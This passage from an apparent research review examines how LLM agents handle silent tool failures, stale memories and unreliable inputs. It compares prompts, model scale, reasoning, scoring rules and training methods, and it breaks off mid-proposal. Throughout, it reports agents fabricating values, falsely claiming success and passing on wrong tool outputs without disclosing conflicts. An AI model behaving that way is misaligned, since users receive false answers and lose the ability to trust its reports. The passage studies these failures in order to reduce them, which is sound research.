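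If each note has a date or version number, a program can pick the newest without a model. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this on the same kind of numbered facts that Poikarayil and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini got 67.2% right when it answered directly from ten retrieved passages, and 78.0% when it first listed the statements that matched the question and code then chose the one with the highest number.

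Most of that gain came from the short, clean list rather than the code. When the model chose from the same kind of list itself, it still scored 76.0%, so it could compare version numbers well enough. The method with code showed no benefit on 45 questions about real changes in long chat histories, where it got 26 right and the direct method got 29. The better argument for using code is that it makes the rule exact and easy to inspect.

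No such rule can catch an implicit conflict, because the date on a note about a broken leg doesn't show that the injury affects cycling. When new information arrives, CUPMem uses a model to look for other areas of the user's life that the information could affect and decide whether each old note is still valid. In a comparison by Xiong and colleagues, CUPMem used about two million tokens per episode, roughly nine times as many as simpler methods. Their own system, TRACE, used fewer tokens but was less accurate, and it gave no consistent benefit when updates were explicit.

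Sun and He use a model and code together to check an agent's draft answer. Checking the draft's claims one by one often fails, because a draft can depend on an old fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas in Seattle may assume that the user still lives there without mentioning it. Even GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption in only 38% of open-ended answers when it checked drafts this way. Their system starts from the memory instead. A model proposes facts that may have changed, and code checks that the quoted evidence exists and that the new statement is later than the old one. A model then checks whether the draft fits the current facts.

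This raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on STALE from 39.5% to 73.6%. The code contributed almost nothing to accuracy, because the model rarely proposed a change with the dates in the wrong order. When the researchers inserted bad proposals, the code rejected all 900 with faulty dates, quotations or reasoning paths, but it accepted all 290 in which the later statement was genuine but did not replace the earlier one.

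A system that looks for outdated memories will also question valid ones. When nothing had changed, the full version rewrote 80% of answers, mostly by adding a question to confirm something about the user. A version that repaired only clear conflicts rewrote 3% of these answers and scored 72.3%, so removing nearly all of those extra questions would lower the score by about one point.

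## What stronger models, longer reasoning and instructions change

Most repairs for ignored filters, lost instructions and outdated memories change the program around the model. It would be simpler to use a stronger model, let it reason for longer, or tell it to be careful. Researchers have tried all three, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted different things, and because the faulty input did not always contain anything for the agent to notice.

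### Longer reasoning

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a model from the same family that answers without long deliberation. Both attempted the same tasks with the same faults. The table shows percentages of trials, with the reasoning model first.

| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed course | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0 / 88.2 | 75.2 / 70.8 | 66.5 / 68.3 |
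| DeepSeek | 78.6 / 82.5 | 74.6 / 65.9 | 38.9 / 42.1 |
| Qwen3 | 67.5 / 84.0 | 92.6 / 74.8 | 44.2 / 46.6 |

Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed course 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, which could be due to chance.

The drop in noticing is clear only for Qwen3. For Claude, it depends on which statistical model is used, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not run. The rates also combine silent faults with faults that produced an error message. The latter made up about 70% of the faulted trials, so the table does not show that reasoning models are worse at catching silent failures in particular. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

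Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less when they wrote a thought before each action, as they normally do. When the agents repeated the 2,100 faulted runs and wrote only the actions, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. It rose for all four models and under every fault, and with partial data it went from 38% to 52%. Honest failures fell from 37.1% to 28.9%, while the share of correct answers hardly moved, from 45.6% to 45.5%. This means the written thoughts had helped agents admit that they lacked the right answer rather than helped them find it.

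Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode. The table shows how often each agent adopted a plausible error, followed by the override rate, which covers only questions the model could answer without the tool.

| Model | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9 / 75.2 | 42.2 / 21.5 | 52.2 / 52.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 63.1 / 38.5 | 32.5 / 24.0 | 39.4 / 37.0 |
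| Qwen3-235B | 75.7 / 66.4 | 38.6 / 21.4 | 37.9 / 34.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7 / 44.1 | 35.5 / 22.7 | 19.2 / 17.0 |

Thinking lowered the adoption of false search results by at least 18 percentage points and of wrong calculations by 13 and 19 points. It helped less with the sub-agent's summaries, where the override rate rose slightly. Thinking probably helped with calculations partly because the model could do more of the arithmetic itself. Without the tool, the smaller model solved 66% of the problems in ordinary mode and 88% in thinking mode.

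An agent that can check a result may not act on the check, though. The smaller model accepted wrong sums in 37% of addition problems without thinking and 8% with it, but it accepted wrong products in 55% of multiplication problems in both modes. With thinking, the rate was just as high for products it could work out without the tool.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kraishan counted remarks while the other two studies scored final answers. If a reasoning model doubts a value in its private reasoning and drops it without comment, it has failed to notice the error by Kraishan's measure but resisted it by Yang's. In the Qwen traces, the models often mentioned a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

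The studies also compared different amounts of reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues compared a little reasoning with none. The other two studies compared long deliberation with an ordinary response, in which the model can still write a few words between tool calls. It may well be that the first few sentences after a tool result help a lot and further deliberation helps less.

The timing of reasoning could matter too. An agent that reasons before a tool call can choose the tool and its arguments, but it can't check a result that hasn't arrived. In the loop Kaynar and colleagues used, every thought after the first follows a tool result, so removing the thoughts also removed the step where the agent might examine that result. Kraishan's reasoning models had a budget of 2,048 tokens for deliberation, but Kraishan doesn't report how much of it they used after tool results. Kraishan suggests that deliberation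 helps a model more with thinking of another course of action than with checking a value. That would fit the results, but none of these studies compared reasoning before a call with reasoning after a result.

The evidence justifies letting an agent write something after each result, but not choosing the reasoning version of a model on the assumption that it will be more careful. It is also unclear how reasoning combines with other measures. For example, Panthi and Abdelfattah switched off extended reasoning in all four models when they tested warnings that list other tools, so those warnings might help a model that reasons more or less than they helped theirs.

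### Larger and newer models

Larger models usually adopt fewer false results. In the main test by Yang and colleagues, five pairs of models differed mainly in size, and the larger model had the lower adoption rate in 13 of 15 comparisons. The difference was sometimes large, as with false claims in summaries, where Gemma-4-12B adopted 61.4% and Gemma-4-31B adopted 22.5%. For web search, the larger models improved by only 4 to 13 percentage points, and for calculations GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more false results than GPT-OSS-20B (58.0% against 54.6%).

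A model's developer mattered more than its size for the calculations. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the wrong numbers, far fewer than GPT-OSS-120B, which is four times as large. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 still adopted about half of the false search results.

Greater ability helps most clearly when the failure produces an explicit error. Kaynar and colleagues normally blocked agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from zero to 4.2%. Both models received the same refusal from the operating system, but only the stronger one could usually fix the cause. Whether an agent should change permissions without asking is a separate question.

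ToolMaze compares loud and silent faults across models most directly. Its 400 tasks use simulated tools for travel, shopping, finance and similar work, and each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. The fault is either loud (an error message) or silent (a wrong value), and either temporary, so that calling the tool again works, or permanent. *When Tools Fail* fitted a line through the results of six open-weight models. For each tenfold increase in model size, completion of fault-free tasks rose by 17.85 percentage points and recovery from faults by 4.88, so recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly.

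That ratio is weak evidence about size, because the six models come from several developers. Two are from the Qwen3.5 family, and one has 11 times as many parameters as the other. The smaller completed 41.5% of fault-free tasks and the larger 42.0%. Their recovery rates were 75.1% and 78.0% after a temporary error message, and 10.9% and 7.1% after a temporary wrong value. Within this family, size made almost no difference to task completion or recovery, so the fitted line may mostly reflect differences between developers.

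Comparing two prompts is more informative. The standard prompt told the agent to complete every part of the task and leave technical details out of its answer. The failure-aware prompt warned that tools can fail or return unexpected data. It told the agent to consider whether fields were present and values reasonable, and to stop and report the failed step if nothing else worked. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed successfully, averaged over temporary and permanent faults. The first figure in each pair is for the standard prompt and the second is for the failure-aware one.

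| Model | No fault, standard prompt | Error message | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 44.9 / 53.9 | 7.9 / 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 38.0 / 57.5 | 5.9 / 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 51.4 / 59.0 | 10.9 / 22.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 46.3 / 51.6 | 8.3 / 15.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 29.6 / 34.8 | 8.4 / 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 30.5 / 36.4 | 2.8 / 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5 | 28.5 / 32.4 | 5.4 / 6.3 |

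With the standard prompt, stronger models were hardly any better at handling wrong values. The seven models completed 42% to 77% of tasks when there was no fault, but only 3% to 11% when a value was wrong. With the failure-aware prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 31 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21, while the smaller Qwen3.5 model and MiniMax-M2.7 gained about one each. The stronger models could evidently handle many of the wrong values, but did so only when prompted to look for them. In the catalogue tests, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly gave more false counts than the other two GPT-5.6 models when there was no warning, but fewer when there was one.

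The wrong values in ToolMaze were easy to recognise, which helps to explain why the prompt produced such large gains. The researchers told the model that generated these values to make every error detectable by common sense or basic logic. Examples include a price of −$50, a count of 10 items next to an empty list, and a confirmed booking with no booking number.

Part of the gain may also come from permission to stop. A quarter of the tasks offered no alternative route, so when the fault was permanent, the agent could succeed only by stopping and reporting it. The standard prompt did not mention that option. The researchers used the failure-aware prompt only on tasks with faults, so it is unknown how often it would make an agent reject good data. The models were current in the first half of 2026, and their successors have since been released.

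According to Yang and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Wang and Vemuri reports that agents defer blindly to graph neural networks (models that make predictions from linked data) and that stronger agents defer more. If the tool is usually more reliable than the agent, deferring more often does not by itself show worse judgement.

In mathematics, models sometimes make the opposite error and trust their own reasoning over a tool's correct output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) audited more than 32,000 cases and found that the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output in 40% to 60% of wrong answers. In over half of these conflicts, the model went with its own reasoning. Looking only at wrong answers overstates how often this happens, because a model that follows a correct calculation usually solves the problem and so is not counted.

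### Asking the agent to check

The failure-aware prompt changed several things at once. Other experiments added a narrower instruction, and the simplest made almost no difference. Kraishan asked the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They detected 60.6% of silent faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it, and their false alarms did not change.

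In 2024, a short disclaimer helped models judge a faulty calculator. Kraishan's explanation is that those models judged a single output on request, while an agent has to notice a problem partway through a longer plan. Unlike ToolMaze's prompt, Kraishan's line also included no examples of a bad result or instructions for handling one. The null result covers one wording and one family of models, so it doesn't settle whether other requests to check would work.

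Kaynar and colleagues added a clause that told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value that no tool had returned. It lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% and barely affected correct answers (45.6% and 44.9%), though the effect depended on the fault.

| Fault | Fabrication without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
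| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data, marked successful | 38% | 40% |

The clause helped agents that knew they had no data. But an agent that adds up half of a table without realizing the rest is missing can follow the clause exactly and still report the wrong total, because every number in the sum came from a tool.

Yang and colleagues tested more specific instructions on six models. The "compare" prompt told the agent to compare the tool's result with what it already knew and with the task's requirements. The "verify" prompt told it to make one further, different check if it found a conflict. The "disclose" prompt told it to report any conflict to the user and explain which claim it had used. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the tool worked and then the adoption rate when the tool returned a plausible error.

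| Tool | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

Yang and colleagues prefer the verify prompt because it lowered adoption without reducing accuracy when the tools worked. They suspect that the compare prompt makes agents doubt good results too. In web search, though, nearly all the accuracy loss under the compare prompt came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% correct, while the other five models moved by less than one point. Qwen3-30B also encountered the false answer on only 204 of the 418 questions under this prompt, compared with 381 under the verify prompt, probably because it stopped searching for many of them and answered from memory.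 The compare prompt may therefore be reasonable for search with other models, but in the summaries the loss was spread over more models.

The averages also hide large differences between models. With the verify prompt, GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate in the calculations fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Gemma-4-31B's stayed at about 20%.

The verify prompt had little chance of working in this test, because further searches and calculations returned the same error. A second check therefore helped only if the agent could work out the truth on its own or find an inconsistency. In ordinary use, a second source might well be correct, so the prompt could help more.

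Adoption is also a poor measure for the disclose prompt, because a false answer with the requested warning still counts as adoption.

### Labelling results as unreliable

Another option is to attach the warning to the result itself. Yang and colleagues labelled every false search result and told the six models to consider the label. The adoption rate was 70.3% for results marked as having low reliability, 74.9% for those marked high and 75.4% when there was no label. A numerical score made less difference (71.5% for 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95). When the label named the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, the rate was between 71% and 72%, so the models hardly distinguished a news agency from a discussion site. No label had a clear effect when the models weren't told to consider it.

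Agents adopted 70% of the answers from sources marked as unreliable, but all the results for a question carried the same label and supported the same false answer, so the agent had no better-rated result to prefer. A label may have more influence when search results disagree. Using an unreliable source can also be reasonable if the agent doesn't know the answer and tells the user that the source is unreliable.

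### Giving failure a name

Sethi and colleagues report the largest effect of any single instruction. They gave agents tool results with no usable value and added a passage that required the agent to begin its answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The passage told the agent to write FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, and it listed examples: an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text or data of the wrong shape.

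On the 688 main items, the passage lowered the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. It improved 92 responses and made one worse. Two other instructions told the agent to verify the result without naming a failure state. One replaced the original instruction to use the tool's value, and 4.5% of responses were still dishonest. The other was added to the original instruction, and 6.5% were still dishonest.

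Sethi and colleagues conclude that the decisive factor is whether the prompt names a state the agent can report instead of answering. This is plausible, since an agent instructed only to answer has no accepted way to withhold an answer. But the passage also lists most of the defects the researchers had planted, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this list from the effect of the two status words. An agent may have written FAILED for "[REDACTED]" because the prompt defined a redacted placeholder as a failure.

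The passage also worked with the standing prompts of three agent frameworks, although less completely.

| Framework | Dishonest rate without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 28.3% | 6.1% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 5.8% |

The CrewAI figures cover only the eight subject areas that the researchers held out when choosing the instruction, so they differ slightly from the rate for all items.

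A program can read the status line without understanding the rest of the answer. When agents wrote FAILED, 99.69% to 99.89% of responses were honest reports. When they left out the line, 46% to 49% were fabrications. A harness could therefore reject any response without a status line and ask for another. The explanation below the line may still be wrong, though, since some agents correctly wrote FAILED and then gave a false reason.

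The test's one serious gap is that every tool result was unusable, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The figures therefore don't show how many good results the passage would make an agent reject. The main results also come from gemini-2.5-flash alone. The researchers tried an instruction to verify the result on three other models, and it lowered fabrication in all three, but they didn't try the status line on those models.

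### Why the same instruction fails when nothing looks wrong

A status line gives the agent a way to report a defect, but doesn't help it find one. In the European revenue example, the agent's prompt is the same whether or not the database applied the condition, so the probability that it writes FAILED must also be the same. Call this probability *p*, and let *f* be the share of replies that are wrong. Out of *N* replies,

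- the agent rejects *fpN* wrong ones;
- the agent rejects (1 − *f*)*pN* correct ones.

If an agent rejects correct and wrong replies at the same rate *p*, and a fraction *f* of replies are wrong, it rejects (1 − *f*)/*f* correct replies for each wrong one it catches. This ratio doesn't depend on *p*, so a more forceful instruction makes the agent reject more replies of both kinds without changing the ratio. For example, if 2% of replies were wrong (an invented figure), the agent would reject 49 correct replies for every wrong one it caught.

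A visible defect removes this limit. A prompt with "#Zx!!" in place of a balance differs from one with a real balance, so the agent can write FAILED for the first and OK for the second. An instruction can then make the agent more likely to write FAILED when the balance is corrupted without making it more likely to do so when the balance is real. Nearly all of Sethi's items have a visible defect, as do the refused file requests where the honesty clause helped.

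ToolMaze's impossible prices and the wrong calculations lie between these extremes, because the agent has to compare the value with something it knows or can work out. An instruction helps only to the extent that the agent can make this comparison, which is probably why the failure-aware prompt helped Gemini 3.1 Pro so much more than the smaller Qwen3.5 model. More reasoning can also help by producing a second figure to compare with the first.

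Even when the prompt contains nothing to compare, an instruction can help if it makes the agent fetch more information. For example, telling the agent to count the rows in a file before adding them up could expose a truncated table. In the catalogue experiments, permission to abstain made a large difference only when a consistency check had given the agent a reason to doubt the count.

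## What an agent should do when it doubts its inputs, and how to train it

Once an agent has a reason to doubt a value, its best response depends on how likely the value is to be wrong and how much a wrong answer would harm the user. Most tests ignore the harm, and models trained to do well on them learn to answer even when they should not.

### When to answer

Let *p* be the probability that a value is wrong, *B* the benefit to the user of a right answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one. Giving no answer counts as zero. Answering then has an expected value of

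(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

which is above zero when *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If the right revenue figure is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 9, the limit is 1/10, so the agent should withhold a figure that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a mistake cost only 1, the limit would be 50%. For a drug dose where a mistake cost 99, it would be 1%. (All these values are invented.)

Agents often answer when the chance of error is too high to justify it. In the catalogue tests by Dip and colleagues, agents' stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning about a count. Taken literally, that is a 57% chance that the count is wrong (*p* = 0.57), so answering makes sense only if a wrong count does less than three quarters as much harm as a right one does good. Yet agents reported the flagged count in 64.4% of the runs in which an earlier version of the check had warned them. The agents that answered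 may have been more confident than average, but few people who ask for a count would consider a wrong one that harmless.

The agent can also give the value with a warning. The user then has to spend some time checking it, which lowers the benefit, but will catch many of the mistakes, which lowers the loss. Suppose a right answer with a warning is worth 0.8 and a wrong one costs 1. With the earlier values of 1 and 9 for a plain answer, the best response is

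- a plain answer if *p* is below 2.4%;
- an answer with a warning if *p* is between 2.4% and 44%;
- a failure report if *p* is higher.

The middle range is wide because a warning removes most of the loss and only a little of the benefit, so it matters that the agents in the overreliance tests almost never warned anyone. If the user ignores the warning, the loss from a wrong answer is 9 again and the middle option loses its advantage.

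### When another check is worth its price

An agent can often lower *p* before it decides. Suppose a check catches a wrong value with probability *d*, raises a false alarm on a right one with probability *a*, and costs *C*. The agent answers if the value passes and withholds it otherwise. For an agent that would have answered anyway, the check pays off if

*pdL* > (1 − *p*)*aB* + *C*

The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost to false alarms plus the resources the check uses. The table uses *B* = 1, *L* = 9, *d* = 80% and *a* = 5%.

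| Chance that the value is wrong | Best choice without a check | Expected value without a check | Expected value with a free check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Answer | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 5% | Answer | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 10% | Either | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 20% | Withhold | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A check is most useful when the agent is close to its limit, because the result is then most likely to change the decision. In the last row, the agent would withhold the value whether or not it passed the check, because even a value that passed would have a 17% chance of being wrong.

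Repeating a call that fails the same way every time has *d* = 0, so it is never worth doing. The count check has a high *d* for the faults it was designed for, and Dip and colleagues found that it needs fewer queries if the harness tests a query's conditions in random order and stops at the first failure. This catches as many faults as the full check, with an average of 2.3 extra queries per faulted result. When the result is correct, no condition fails, so the harness still has to test them all.

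Their harness also bases its response on how reliable the check is. If a learned rule has held on *n* fault-free results, the harness estimates the rule's false-alarm rate at 1/(*n* + 2) and withholds a value only if this is at most 1%, which takes at least 98 clean examples. No learned rule in their tests had more than 52, so the harness only warned when a result broke one. Withholding the values instead made little difference, with 32.1% of workflows completed compared with 33.5% under warnings. The estimate also doesn't account for how common faults are. If they are very rare, most rejections will still be false alarms.

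### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault may be temporary, and the call only reads data | A repeated payment or message |
| Cross-check | Another route to the value is unlikely to share the fault | Extra calls and time |
| Answer with a warning | The value is probably right, and the user can check it | Users stop reading frequent warnings |
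| Report the failure | No route gives a value that is reliable enough | The user gets no answer |
| Ask | The user knows what is missing | An interruption |

Error messages often show which response fits. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training agents to recover from tool failures, lists a recommended action for each common error. For an internal server error, the agent should retry, waiting longer each time, and give up after three or four attempts. If it lacks permission, it should stop and report this, because retrying will not change its permissions.

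Their advice for malformed output is riskier. If a retry does not help, they recommend a more lenient parser or another tool. But malformed output has often been cut off, as they note, and a lenient parser can make half a table with an unclosed bracket look complete, which removes the only visible sign of the failure.

Asking the user is often the best response to a doubtful memory or a summary that may have dropped an instruction, because the user knows the answer and can usually give it in a few words. But questions are a nuisance when nothing is wrong, as with the memory checker that rewrote 80% of valid answers, mostly by adding a question.

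False alarms also reduce the value of later warnings. At the noticing rates Kraishan measured, and with 2% of calls failing silently, about 4.3% of alarms would be true. If each real failure wastes 9 units of the user's effort, checking an alarm saves an average of 0.39 units. If checking takes more effort than that, the user would be right to ignore the alarms, including the true ones. If half of the alarms were true, checking each one would save an average of 4.5 units.

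### What OpenAI asks of its models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. One of the spec's five values is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent that invents a balance, claims to have run tests it never ran or hides a conflict between two figures does not meet this standard.

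The update also adds a section on how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, and another on human oversight, under which models should make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Newsroom America summarizes the guidance on context as using such evidence to understand people's intentions and preferences. That applies more directly to a dropped instruction or an outdated home address than to an inflated count.

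These principles favour an honest report over a made-up value, but they do not set a limit for *p*. OpenAI leaves such cases to the model's judgement, writing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Examples could make the standard more precise, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. His complaint is about the examples in general. For tool results, a difficult case would be a figure that the user needs within a minute and that has a 15% chance of being wrong.

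The Model Spec also describes intended behaviour, which may differ from what the models do. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

A benchmark that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else sets *L* to zero. A guess then has an expected score of 1 − *p* and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher unless the answer is certain to be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods confidently after training. Developers tune models to do well on such tests, so the models learn to guess, as students do on exams that don't penalise mistakes.

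Kalai and colleagues point out that this kind of grading still rewards agents with tools for guessing when a search fails to find a reliable answer. Suppose two agents each get 100 questions, the tool fails on 20 of them, and both agents answer the other 80 correctly. One reports the 20 failures and finishes with 80 correct answers, while the other guesses on those 20, is right twice, and finishes with 82.

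| | Honest agent | Guessing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 82 |
| Wrong | 0 | 18 |
| No answer | 20 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 80 | 82 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 80 | −80 |

Under ordinary scoring, the guessing agent ranks higher even though 18 of its users received false answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score below a helpful answer with mistakes. They argue that adding a few tests for made-up facts won't help much while the main rankings keep rewarding guesses.

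They propose changing the main tests instead. The instructions for each question would state a confidence level *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, which gives the same 10% limit as the earlier example. Stating the level matters because the harm from a mistake depends on the user and the task, so no single hidden penalty would suit everyone. It also lets evaluators check whether a model follows the rule, because such a model should answer fewer questions as *t* rises and get a larger share of them right.

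The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much of agents' fabrication comes from scoring. A penalty affects only mistakes that the model suspects, so it would not help with a truncated table that looks complete. Penalties should help more in cases like the Qwen runs where the reasoning contained the correct product but the answer gave the tool's wrong one.

### Training on failures that announce themselves

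PALADIN is the largest training effort considered here. Vuddanti and colleagues produced more than 50,000 example runs from tasks in ToolBench, a collection of tool-use problems. When a tool failed, they cut the run at that point and had GPT-5 write the rest, with steps such as retrying, switching tools or stopping with an explanation. About 80% of the examples contained a failure. They then trained four open models to imitate the examples, with extra weight on the recovery steps.

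The trained agent also gets help when an error occurs. A search step finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and supplies the matching recovery action. The table shows the percentage of failures each agent recovered from.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with a critic and a list of actions | Trained, without stored failures | Trained, with stored failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
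| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

Training also made false claims of success less common. Llama-3.1-8B made them after 82.4% of failures before training and 19.3% afterwards, again with the stored failures available.

But the second column shows that much of the gain did not require training. In that setup, a second model looked for errors after each call, and the agent chose from a prepared list of recovery actions. All four models recovered more often this way than after training without the stored failures.

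The method provides little evidence about silent failures, because most of the errors in its catalogue produce an obvious signal, such as an HTTP error code, a timeout or text that a parser rejects. GPT-5 also wrote the recovery steps, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained agents may have partly learned to match GPT-5's behaviour and grading. The paper reports the same recovery rates for new kinds of error as for its main test, so it is unclear whether the two results are independent. None of its four metrics measures how often an agent treats a good result as a failure.

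### Training against plausible errors

Yang and colleagues trained models on the harder problem of false search results. They used factual questions paired with synthetic search results, and compared several standard methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate successful runs. The "recovery" version also includes runs in which the agent resisted a false result.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model two responses to the same false result and trains it to prefer the one that resists.
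- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewards the model's own attempts when the answer is correct, whether the search results are true or false.

Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers with true search results, followed by the adoption rate with plausible false ones.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning with recovery | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
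| Qwen3-30B | 92.8 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 78.6 | 91.1 / 78.4 | 92.1 / 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5 / 68.8 | 85.6 / 78.6 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 94.7 / 71.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5 / 67.2 | 91.9 / 71.6 | 95.2 / 66.1 | 95.5 / 68.1 |

DPO was the only one of these methods that lowered adoption of false answers for all three models. The largest drop was only 4.7 percentage points, and the same model lost 1.7 points of accuracy when given true results. Fine-tuning on examples of resistance made two of the models adopt more false answers. All three tested versions of on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides the student on the student's own attempts, raised adoption and lowered accuracy.

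A likely reason is that training could help only when the model knows the answer or can find a conflict. Rewarding correct answers does not encourage the model to report a conflict it cannot resolve.

### Changing the model's internal state

For calculations, the models' activations, the long lists of numbers they compute while reading text, do seem to contain information about the error. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations just after the first tool result to tell whether the code executor had returned a correct or a corrupted number. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B.

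This result fits the finding that agents often doubt a number in their reasoning and then report it anyway. But it covers arithmetic, which these models can mostly do themselves, and half of the corrupted numbers had the wrong sign. It doesn't show that a model also carries an internal signal when rows are missing or a filter was ignored.

The researchers then tried activation steering. They took the average difference between the model's activations after corrupted and correct results, and added a multiple of it while the model wrote its answer. This pushes the model towards the state it is in after a corrupted result. On 100 new problems, a mild push made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer wrong numbers and give more correct answers, with no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. The other two models also adopted fewer wrong numbers but gained much less accuracy. With the strongest push, all three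 lost accuracy even when the tool was right.

Steering applies the same push to good and bad results, so it works much like a general instruction to be suspicious. The classifier might be more useful as a check in the harness, which could warn the agent or ask for a second calculation only when the activations suggest an error. The classifier would first have to work on kinds of error absent from its training data.

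### Training a model to refuse or to repair

Dip and colleagues trained two small models on the catalogue task, with the result of the count check shown as a warning. The only fault in training was that the service dropped the last condition of a query. They trained one version of each model to refuse after a failed check and another to work out the right count. They also trained a third version of Phi-4-mini by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for false equations. Every column of the table except the last shows the percentage of wrong answers.

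| Model and training | Fault from training | New faults | Fault that passes the check | Correct with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, untrained | 100.0 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, refuse | 0.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, repair | 0.0 | 45.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 28.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B, refuse | 0.0 | 8.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
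| Mistral-7B, repair | 0.0 | 42.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

All the trained models handled the familiar fault perfectly, so they would have scored the same on a test with only that fault. On new faults, the models that had learned to refuse gave far fewer wrong answers. Refusing after a failed check is right whatever the fault, but a repair meant for a dropped condition gives a wrong count when the service has made a different mistake.

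The gap grew when the models' output was more random. On two of the new faults, Phi-4-mini was wrong in 6.1% of cases after training to refuse, 59.4% after reinforcement learning and 90.0% after training to repair.

The models had learned to act on the check rather than to recognise bad counts. When the service adjusted its replies so that the check passed, every trained model was wrong every time. Training to refuse carried over to new faults only because the harness still ran the check and showed the models the result. A developer who already has such a check can enforce it in the harness, which is simpler and needs no training. Training would be more useful for evidence that ordinary code cannot easily interpret, such as a contradiction between two documents.

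### A possible training mixture

These results suggest the following proposal for training an agent to handle silent failures. None of the studies above tested it as a whole.

**Episodes.** Each task would appear in a clean version and in one or more versions with a fault. Every silent fault would leave evidence that the agent could find in the payload, in other text it has read, or by making another call. Without such evidence, the agent could learn only how often to refuse.

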